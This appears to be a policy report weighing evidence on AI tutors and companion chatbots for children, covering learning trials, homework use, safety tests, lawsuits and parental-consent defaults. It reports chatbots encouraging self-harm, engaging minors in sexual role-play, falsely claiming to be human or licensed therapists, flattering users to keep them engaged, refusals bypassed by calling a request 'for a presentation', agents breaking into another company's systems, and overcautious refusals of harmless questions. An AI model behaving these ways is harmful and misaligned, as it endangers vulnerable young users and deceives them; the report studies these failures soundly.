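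A chatbot can improve pupils' work but reduce what they learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, use a simple model of a student writing an essay. The student's new knowledge is *K* = *θ*₁*r* + *θ*₂*w*, where *r* is effort spent on reading and research, *w* is effort spent on writing, and each *θ* is how much a unit of that effort teaches. Before AI, even students who cared only about marks had to learn something to earn them. A chatbot that explains a difficult passage raises *θ*₁, but one that writes the essay removes a reason to make either kind of effort, because the mark no longer depends on it.

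Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, discouraging learners from simply taking answers raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the Turkish trial, for example, learners who used GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used GPT Base. In one of the other two experiments, learners learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led learners to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Telling pupils to use a chatbot responsibly may therefore achieve little.

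An open chatbot can still help people learn. In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI (the researchers provided ChatGPT with GPT-4o) scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Nobody could use AI in either test. Most users asked it to explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work for them submitted much better essays, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than those of students who were forbidden to use it. This last comparison involves very few students, and they chose how to use the chatbot.

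The participants were adults at a selective college, who were offered a prize draw for good answers and had little else to do in the room. A 13-year-old at home can finish the homework in ten minutes and do something else.

### Open chatbots and homework

The largest study of homework found that pupils who started using chatbots got better homework marks and much worse exam marks. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. According to The Decoder, the share who said they used AI rose from almost none to about 80%, and they mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

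Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare score changes between those who had started and those who had not. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, and the time they spent on homework fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

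Strömberg and colleagues found that most of the loss was among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the chatbot was doing the homework. Users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

No one randomly assigned these pupils to use AI. Some may have turned to a chatbot because they were already falling behind, and comparing changes over time cannot fully rule that out. A drop of a fifth in exam scores is also surprisingly large for a change in how pupils do homework. The direction is more believable than the size because it agrees with the Turkish trial and with *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a non-randomised study of millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform. That study, some of whose authors work for the platform's owner, found that learners spent less time on problems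 after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them.

### Trials with an adult in charge

At least five trials have tested AI in schools where an adult set the work or supervised it. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank after-school programme in Nigeria. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested a Google model on Eedi, a British maths platform. Contractor and Reyes summarise a 2026 trial by the LearnLM Team in Sierra Leone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, a commercial tutor for England's GCSE exams. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in Tennessee.

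| Trial | Pupils | AI and supervision | Comparison | Effect on later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria, 2024 | 759 tested, about 15 years old | Copilot with GPT-4 (older model); teachers guided 12 after-school sessions | No extra sessions | English: +0.24 standard deviations |
| LearnLM Team, Britain, 2025 | 165, aged 13–15 | LearnLM; a human tutor checked every message | Human tutors, or pre-written hints | Next topic: 66% correct, against 61% with human tutors and 56% with hints |
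| LearnLM Team, Sierra Leone, 2026, in Contractor and Reyes | 1,423 tested, grades 7–8 | Gemini's Guided Learning, in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | Usual lessons | Maths: +0.26 standard deviations |
| Harrison and colleagues, England, 2026 | 644 tested, Years 9–10 | Medly; one set activity a week for four weeks | Pupils' own revision for the same time | Science: +0.33 standard deviations |
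| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee, 2024–26 | About 2,700 scheduled, grades 6–8 | Khan Academy with Khanmigo, in daily remedial sessions | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Maths: +0.06 to +0.08 standard deviations a year |

The Nigerian gain cannot be credited to AI alone, because the programme also gave pupils up to 18 extra hours of English. Teachers walked round keeping pairs of pupils on task, and the opening prompts instructed Copilot to act as a tutor. Half of the comparison group and over a third of the AI group missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues still found a gain under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils. However, the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and AI, halved when they left out one large school. Their claim that six weeks produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of school depends on how little Nigerian pupils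 usually gain in a year, and does not mean that pupils covered two years of lessons.

In Sierra Leone, classes used the AI in existing lessons, so extra teaching time is a less likely explanation for the results, though Google was testing its own product.

The British trial provides the least evidence of how an AI tutor performs on its own, because a human tutor decided whether to send the messages LearnLM drafted when a pupil got a question wrong. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with at most a tiny edit, and a later review of 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its lead over pre-written hints is much less likely to be due to chance. Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented the tutor to pupils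 as human, and that pupils might try less hard for a chatbot.

Medly's result is the most encouraging for ordinary revision. Pupils using Medly answered exam questions and got feedback for about 30 minutes a week, while a comparison group spent the same time revising with whatever they liked. The Medly group averaged 14.0 out of 35 on the final test, and the comparison group averaged 11.4. But 31% of the pupils who started did not take the test, with more missing from the comparison group, and the test covered only the topic they had been revising. Harrison and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

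The Tennessee trial found the smallest gains, but it is probably the best guide for a school district. It ran for two school years in 18 middle schools and used the district's standard maths test. Many comparison pupils already had other practice software. The effect was close to zero (0.02) in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more. Short trials whose tests closely match the practised material tend to produce larger effects than a district will see in a year of ordinary schooling. A district should therefore plan for an effect near Tennessee's and not count on 0.3.

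### Results from universities, and the pooled studies

Results in trials with adults also depend on how teachers set up the AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let lecturers design their own AI tools, then randomly chose which classes would start using them immediately and which a term later. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Many of the tools set practice questions or asked students to explain their reasoning. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, but was too small to show which designs worked best.

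*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a course on mathematical proof. Students who got an AI helper earlier scored 2.6 points higher on homework than those who got it later. On the next exam, which they took without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower, though that difference could easily be chance. Homework scores alone would have suggested that the helper was working.

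*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming courses and found an average learning gain of 0.14, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.47. Some of those studies let students use the AI during the final test, and the pooled result depended heavily on whether they did. Because the average mixes tests taken with and without AI, it cannot show how much students learned.

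One earlier meta-analysis, *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking*, has been retracted. The retraction is listed in the references of *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in maths education. The retracted paper's figures are not reliable evidence, even if a vendor's brochure cites them. For other studies, it helps to check whether pupils took the final test without AI.

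### Whether guided modes hold

A hint-only mode protects learning only if pupils can't easily leave it. GPT Tutor was a separate program, and the schools in Tennessee used a version of Khanmigo set up to withhold answers. By contrast, *AI and learning* (Gomes and Ibrahim, 2025) describes Google's Guided Learning as a path that people "can choose" in Gemini.

Pupils can also leave Guided Learning easily, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's January tests found, and Torney reports that Gemini would write full essays or complete homework when asked. The AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments that the institute tried. These tests did not measure learning, and software changes quickly, but they show that a pupil could easily get answers. The good result for Guided Learning in Sierra Leone came from lessons where a teacher could see what pupils were doing, so it shouldn't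 be used to predict what happens when pupils use it alone at home.

Even a mode that pupils cannot switch off may reveal too much. One lecturer in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

Withholding answers for too long can also make pupils lose interest. In the British trial, 44% of the human tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. One tutor said that frustrated pupils "lost complete interest in the question". A pupil working alone has no human tutor to step in and may open another chatbot.

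A teacher can check a guided mode in a few minutes with a pupil's test account by pasting in a homework question and asking for the answer. If the tutor refuses, the teacher can claim to be stuck and ask again, then look for a button that leaves the mode. The teacher can also put the same question into the search engine on the school's laptops, because a strict tutor does little good if pupils can easily find the answer there.

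### From access to regular use

Most pupils who are given learning software use it far less than its makers recommend. Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem" in 2024, because only about one pupil in 20 reached the recommended amount. Oreopoulos and Low explain that the most impressive results for the software often come from this small group. These pupils chose to use it heavily and might have done well anyway, so their gains are a poor guide to what other pupils would gain. The typical American user of Khan Academy practises for a few hours a year, while the roughly 30 minutes a week that Khan Academy recommends would come to about 18 hours over a 36-week school year.

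Tennessee largely solved this problem by putting the practice in the timetable. Pupils assigned to the programme averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy. That average includes pupils who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. Pupils still attending the sessions in the second year averaged 45 minutes.

Pupils who practised regularly did not regularly use the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils in the second year to records of their exercises. Although 96% had messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil did so on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

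Most of the gain probably came from the practice. For each hour of practice, pupils gained about as much as earlier research had found on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but among pupils who had mastered a similar number of skills, those who chatted more with the tutor did not improve more. The trial cannot isolate the effect of the tutor, Khanmigo, because pupils who got it also got the practice programme. LA School Report wrote that pupils would have gained about as much without "the program", but the finding applies only to the AI tutor, and the programme as a whole did raise scores.

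Khan Academy replied that the best figure is 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated gain for a pupil who took part for the whole of the second year. Oreopoulos and Low get this figure by dividing 0.084, the average effect on all pupils assigned to the programme that year, by 61%, the share of the time that those pupils were in the sessions. It is a fair estimate of what full participation can do, although it is too high if pupils kept benefiting after they left. A district estimating what a default would achieve needs the lower figure, 0.084, because its average will also include pupils who stop. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, told Chalkbeat that the tutor's release had been a "non-event" for students.

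The trial also includes the closest thing to a test of a default inside an AI tutor. Pupils originally had to click on Khanmigo to open it, but on 29 January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. The share of exercises in which pupils sent a message did not detectably change, even when they had made a mistake. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have hidden a small effect. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to become active throughout practice.

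More prompting might work better. In a small experiment with one class in the same district, researchers varied whether pupils had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the gain on a test a week later was small and uncertain. Oreopoulos and Low also describe a reading platform in American elementary schools where human tutors encouraged children to use the software. The children used it more, but their reading did not improve, so a vendor's report of increased use is not evidence of learning.

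### Which default the learning evidence favours

For a restricted tutor that a teacher uses in lessons, the evidence favours giving pupils access by default and letting parents refuse. The trials found modest gains and no sign that pupils learned less. Opt-in would leave out most of the class if parents responded as they did in Washington, and a teacher can hardly plan a lesson around a tool that only a few pupils have. Harrison and colleagues relied on the headteacher's consent for similar reasons, arguing that asking every parent to agree can leave out some kinds of pupil more than others.

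Turning the tutor on is easier than finding staff and time for it. Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year, but Tennessee already had staff and time set aside for remedial maths. A district that pays for the licences but gives teachers no time for the tutor should expect results closer to Holt's 5%. The default setting will hardly affect average learning there, so the district can choose it on other grounds, such as privacy or the risk of personal conversations.

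For an open chatbot used for homework at home, the evidence on learning favours opt-in. Many pupils left alone with a tool that can do their homework let it do so, and neither they nor their parents are likely to notice while homework marks are rising. This judgement is less certain than the one about lessons, because the evidence from homes is not randomised and the Turkish trial took place in class. The drawback of an "off" default is that some pupils would have used the chatbot to get a difficult idea explained, as most of the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's study did, and may have no one else to ask. Parents who opt in can reduce the risk by having the child attempt each problem before opening the chatbot.

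A general-purpose chatbot with an optional study mode should get the same default as one without a study mode when pupils use it alone. A school that wants the chatbot on by default for lessons can ask the vendor to lock it in study mode, or can limit access to class time.

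## Evidence of harm and benefit from companion chatbots

Chatbots have given dangerous replies to adults posing as teenagers, and several families blame chatbots for a child's death. But nobody has measured how often companion chatbots harm or help the children who use them. Anyone setting a default for companions has to weigh severe failures against benefits that researchers have studied mainly in adults.

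### Tests in which adults pose as teenagers

In April 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory published tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions. Torney (2025) told a Senate committee that testers used accounts modelled on teenagers' and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports that the companions readily joined in sexual role-play, sometimes suggested that users harm themselves or others, and claimed to be real despite disclaimers. Common Sense Media gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable", and advised that nobody under 18 should use them. Its announcement gives no count of these failures.

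*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and ten general-purpose assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three emergencies (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use) with each chatbot. Two paediatricians then graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

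| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companions | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Replied appropriately | 22% | 83% |
| Showed empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Named a specific service to contact | 11% | 73% |

Companions did worse even on empathy, which is much of what they are meant to offer. The percentages weight every chatbot equally, regardless of how many people use it, and each chatbot was tested on each emergency only once. Nine of the 15 companions had a minimum age of 18.

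In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) played three troubled teenagers seeking approval for six bad ideas. Ten chatbots, some of them sold as therapists, endorsed the ideas in about a third of cases (19 out of 60 in the text, though the tables add up to 20). Nine supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room without speaking to another human, accounting for almost half of the endorsements. None supported trying cocaine. Three approved of the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising a reference to suicide. Clark praised the chatbots and pressed them to take a position, so the results apply best to teenagers who are looking for agreement.

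Chatbots generally handle explicit statements of distress better than hints. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found that newer models responded much better than before when a simulated teenager said outright that they wanted to die. But the models still missed warning signs spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often reveal suicidal thoughts. In one test described in the review, a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to researchers posing as a 13-year-old. When it refused, they could often get the information by saying it was "for a presentation". Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise other mental-health conditions.

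The school version of Gemini has some of the same weaknesses. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated it "High" risk after tests covering 13 mental-health topics. The chatbot spotted some clear crises in short chats but missed signs of psychosis and mania. When it raised a concern, it dropped the subject if the tester said "there's nothing wrong with me". In one test on an under-18 account, it responded well to a statement about self-harm and then, in the next exchange, listed poisonous household chemicals.

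The same assessment found strengths in Gemini, which consistently told pupils that it was a computer, refused romantic role-play and ended some unsafe conversations. The "High" rating also covers problems unrelated to companionship or mental health, such as poor grading and badly drafted legal documents for teachers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) had given the same rating to the home versions for under-13s and teenagers.

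Tests like these show what a product can do. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how many children raise such subjects, how many act on a bad reply, and what those children would have done without the chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues found no study of real conversations between distressed children and chatbots. Test results also go out of date. After Character.AI added safety measures, Oberoi (2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*) could not reproduce the behaviour that the lawsuit describes. One journalist's failed attempt does not show that the problem is gone, but a district judging a product should look for tests of the current version.

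### Which teenagers like a chatbot that talks like a friend

In one experiment, most young teenagers and many of their parents preferred a chatbot that sounded like a friend. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored the pupil's ideas. Both chatbots encouraged the pupil to speak to the group. One used lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens", while the other said that AI has no feelings.

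Among those who chose one chatbot or liked both equally, 67% of children preferred the friend-like version and 14% the plainer one, while 53% of parents preferred the friend-like version for their child and 29% the plainer one. Children felt closer to the friend-like chatbot and trusted it more, but did not find it reliably more helpful.

Children who preferred the friend-like version had, on average, worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. Their anxiety was still close to the scale's average of 50, with a score of 51.3 compared with 44.9 for the other group (the standard deviation is 10). Symptoms of depression did not clearly differ between the groups. The friend-like style therefore seems to appeal to ordinary teenagers, and perhaps more strongly to those who have difficulties at home.

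The children only read the conversations, so the experiment cannot show how talking to such a chatbot for months affects a child. It does suggest that requiring parents' consent would not by itself keep children away from friend-like chatbots, since more than half of these parents preferred one.

### Cause and selection

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), found that most of the research consists of surveys taken at one time. If such a survey finds that teenagers who use companions are lonelier than others, it cannot show whether the companions made them lonely or loneliness led them to the companions.

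One study reviewed by Nagata and colleagues followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. Distressed adolescents turned to AI largely to escape their feelings or to find connection. This supports the view that distress leads to dependence on AI, at least in this group. Nagata and colleagues still think it plausible that heavy use makes existing problems worse, for instance by replacing time with friends.

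*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion users, found a tiny, indirect link between heavier chatbot use and lower well-being. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower well-being. Through continued use, one standard deviation more use at the start was associated with well-being an estimated 0.03 standard deviations lower. The researchers found no direct link between early use and later well-being.

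Users who talked to chatbots more also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and well-being. But Zhang and colleagues measured that time in the same follow-up survey as later chatbot use and well-being, so they could not establish which came first. Losing a friend, for example, might have made someone feel worse and use the chatbot more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out. The study covered Character.AI users in general and did not focus on teenagers.

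*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning 183 people to either chat daily with a companion or play word games for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial is useful evidence against the claim that everyone who tries a companion gets hooked, but much weaker evidence about a lonely 14-year-old who seeks one out and talks to it every night for a year.

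### Comfort and company

Many users say companions help them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which drew on social-media posts and users' own accounts, found that companions gave people emotional validation, a safe place to express themselves and chances to build social confidence. It also found over-reliance and withdrawal from other people.

Lonely users may benefit most from companion chatbots. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among those who were very lonely. If the same were true of children, an "off" default would most disadvantage the loneliest. But that study found an association in adults, and the same article cites other studies that link heavy use to more loneliness and dependence.

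Chatbots could both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted later loneliness. The students were past school age, and the results show which changes tended to come first but don't establish what caused them.

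The best evidence that chatbots benefit young people does not easily apply to companions. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled studies of adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced distress overall. The most consistent results came from retrieval chatbots, which choose from existing replies and so cannot generate a dangerous new one. Results varied more for generative chatbots, the kind used for today's companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly rates the evidence for short-term relief from structured therapy chatbots as stronger than the evidence that companions reduce loneliness, which it rates as emerging at best.

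For many teenagers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* notes that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year and that 40% of those received no mental-health care, so about 7% of adolescents had an episode and went without care. For some of them, a chatbot could be better than nothing even if it is worse than a counsellor, but nobody has shown this for companion chatbots.

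### Deaths and lawsuits

Lawsuits describe the worst outcomes in most detail, but few of their claims have been tested in court. The first widely reported case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that his long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots led to his death. The parties settled, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The settlement did not establish whether the chatbots caused his death.

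The family of a 16-year-old who died in 2025 blames ChatGPT for his death. Zuromski and colleagues write that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note. If the record confirms this, the chatbot acted in a way any counsellor would recognise as dangerous. A court would still have to decide whether he would have lived if he had not used the chatbot.

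States have brought their own cases. Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, a fuller version of which became public in October 2026, alleges that chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed mental-health professional, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Clark's tests lend this some support, since two Character.AI characters told him they were licensed therapists.

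On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also allege that OpenAI flattered users and imitated human emotion to keep them talking, and collected children's data without proper consent. A state could win on the main charge by showing that OpenAI misled parents, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

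The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations. They quote admissions by OpenAI, but those concern AI agents that broke into another company's systems, not conversations with children. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. Four private suits followed the same day from an organisation that had already helped file a dozen.

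No known judgment has found that a chatbot caused a child's death, but Character.AI restricted minors' use after the early lawsuits. Those limits may not last, because the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits are voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A legislature would have to write the limits into law to ensure that they survive a sale.

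### Why trials miss rare harms

A harm can be too rare for an ordinary trial to detect and still affect many children. If companions caused one extra life-threatening crisis a year for every 10,000 teenage users, ten million users would have 1,000 extra crises a year. In a trial that gave companions to 1,000 teenagers for a year, the expected number of extra crises would be 0.1, so there would probably be none.

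Finding no cases of harm among 1,000 teenagers would prove little, because the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, or 30 times the one-in-10,000 rate in this example. That figure comes from a standard approximation, in which the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3/*n* when none of *n* people suffers a harm.

Life-threatening crises also happen without chatbots, so a trial has to show that they are more frequent with them. If the rate is *p*₁ with companions and *p*₂ without, the number of teenagers needed in each group is roughly

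*n* = 7.84 (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If companions doubled the rate from one in 10,000 to two, each group would need about 235,000 teenagers. These rates are invented, but no study of companions has come anywhere near that size. Zuromski and colleagues found no research at all that had followed young people to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

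Lawsuits record terrible cases but not how many children used the same product safely. Since most American teenagers use chatbots, most of those who died by suicide would probably have used one even if chatbots had no effect. Transcripts can show more than chatbot use, including whether the chatbot encouraged the suicide or tried to get help, but not how common such harm is.

Trials would miss rare benefits for the same reason. A companion that talked one teenager in 10,000 out of suicide would look useless in a study of 1,000. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* raises the possibility that companions act as a lifeline for some students in acute distress. Nobody yet knows whether companions prevent more deaths than they cause.

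The choice of default depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. Parents or legislatures can turn companions on if they later prove helpful, although some children will have gone without comfort in the meantime, but nobody can undo deaths if companions that were on by default turn out to cause them. The casual users whom an "off" default mainly deters also probably have less to gain than lonely teenagers. These are good reasons to make companions opt-in for minors, even though the average effects look small. They are weaker reasons for a complete ban, which would also overrule parents who know their child and judge that a companion would help.

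### The case against restriction

ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, accepts that children's suicides call for regulation and supports rules requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. But it opposes banning chatbots for minors, because chatbots are available at any hour and some children have no adult they can safely talk to about their sexuality, health or home life. ITIF also argues that bans would force adults to prove their age, that children would get around the bans, and that research does not support calling chatbots addictive. It prefers good parental controls, including one that limits a chatbot's flattery.

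The digital-rights group EFF objects to requiring parents' permission for older teenagers to use AI assistants. It argues that since a 17-year-old can borrow a library book or search Google without permission, they should also be able to ask an AI assistant about the same topic.

EFF's comparison with library books works well for factual questions. It works less well for companions, which can tell users that they care about them or agree with a plan to stop seeing friends. The trial with word games strongly supports ITIF's position on addiction, but ITIF's defence of flattery is much weaker. ITIF cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering chatbots even when the advice was bad, and concludes that users want them. But if people prefer chatbots that mislead them, their preference is poor evidence that the chatbots are good for them. Nagata and colleagues cite research in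 which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility in a dispute.

Relying on parental controls also has a practical problem, since very few parents turn on the tools in their children's apps. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, argues that parents should not have to anticipate every way a chatbot might endanger their child, and that companies should have a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation not tech oversight* points to health bodies that issued advice about screens while scientists were still debating the evidence. Legislators who followed that example would protect children from AI companions without waiting for a perfect trial.

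Many of ITIF's objections are to bans, and an opt-in rule avoids some of them because parents can still consent. It does not help teenagers whose problems come from their parents. A legislature could partly address this by letting older teenagers decide for themselves, or by exempting crisis support from the consent rule, much as a school might let pupils see a counsellor without first asking their parents.

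### When a tutor is also a companion

A tutor that can discuss feelings can also serve as a companion, and people often mix the two uses. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 331 people were still using chatbots after a year. Over that year, the number of them who described more than one kind of use rose from 153 to 180, and the number who described companionship rose from 173 to 217. They had all chosen Character.AI, so a school tutor would probably lead to less companionship use, but pupils who already have the chatbot open for homework don't need to look for a companion elsewhere.

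Schools cannot limit Gemini to study help, and pupils can use it at any hour. According to Common Sense Media, a teacher can build a version with special instructions for a class, but pupils can always open the ordinary chatbot instead. Even Gemini's Guided Learning mode will discuss unrelated topics, such as collecting Pokémon cards. Only administrators can look up transcripts afterwards, and schools have few ways to get an alert when a pupil is in trouble.

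A general-purpose tutor is probably less dangerous in each conversation than a companion, but far more children can end up using it if it is on by default. In Brewster and colleagues' tests, about 17% of the general-purpose assistants' conversations were not appropriate, compared with 78% of the companions'. If those rates held in real use, and five times as many children in crisis used the tutor as used the companion, the tutor would produce slightly more inappropriate conversations in total. In the Washington trial, automatic enrolment reached more than eight times as many families as the easier form of opt-in.

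The number of children in crisis who confide in a tutor may not rise as fast as enrolment, and "inadequate" does not always mean harmful. But a lower failure rate alone does not make a general-purpose chatbot safe to turn on for everyone.

Blocking every mention of feelings would create a different risk, because a pupil who types "I can't do this any more" during a maths exercise may mean the maths or may be asking for help. Zuromski and colleagues describe chatbots so cautious that they refuse harmless questions such as "What is suicide?". They also argue that giving a distressed child a phone number is not enough. A school's AI tutor should instead acknowledge what the pupil has written, direct the pupil to a specific adult at the school and alert that adult. The school also has to decide who receives an alert sent at 11 p.m., or make the tutor available only when someone is on duty.

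If a vendor's tutor keeps to school subjects and handles distress in this way, the evidence on companions is no strong reason to abandon the opt-out default that the learning trials support for supervised lessons. The risk of personal conversations with a general-purpose chatbot is a further reason to limit access to supervised class time or to wait for a parent's agreement. Before choosing, the administrator can sign in to a test pupil account, mention feeling left out while asking for homework help, and add further hints over the next ten messages. A school counsellor should judge the replies, because a warm reply can still be unsafe.

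## Which children gain and which lose

Supporters of opt-out often argue that it is fairer, because opt-in leaves out children whose parents don't answer school messages. The Washington trial gave this only weak support. Research on parental consent provides stronger evidence that opt-out enrols far more children, and often more of those who are struggling. But equal enrolment does not guarantee equal benefit, and an unsupervised chatbot that is on by default could widen the gap between pupils.

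### Whom a signed form leaves out

Schools have long had to choose between opt-in and opt-out consent for health surveys and screening programmes. Researchers call opt-in consent "active consent". It differs from active choice because a parent who ignores the form has in effect refused.

Koning and van der Rijst cite two meta-analyses of participation rates, one of 11 studies and one of 38 studies of mental-health screening in schools (*The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, 2026). Liu, Cox and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 104,074 children to see who was missing (*The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors*, 2017).

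The closest parallel to a school chatbot is a depression screening programme in an American school district, because it also offered pupils a service. When the district switched from opt-out to signed permission, participation fell from 85% to 66% (Chartier, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2008, *Passive versus active parental permission*). It fell more among groups at higher risk of depression, who had the most to gain from screening.

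Strugnell, Orellana and colleagues (2018) measured the height and weight of primary-school pupils in Australia in two successive years and changed little except the consent rule. Their paper, *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight*, also describes a smaller study in Oklahoma.

| Study | Took part under opt-in | Took part under opt-out | Pupils under-represented with opt-in |
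|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of 11 studies, in Koning and van der Rijst | 30–60% | 90–100% | Not given |
| Meta-analysis of 38 screening studies, in Koning and van der Rijst | 55–58% | 90–96% | Not given |
| Liu and colleagues, 15 studies | Lower | Higher | Boys, older pupils, African Americans, pupils who used alcohol or drugs |
| Chartier and colleagues, United States | 66% | 85% | Pupils at higher risk of depression |
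| Strugnell and colleagues, Australia | 36% | 84–86% | Overweight girls |
| Oklahoma study, in Strugnell and colleagues | 37% | 97% | No clear difference in weight |

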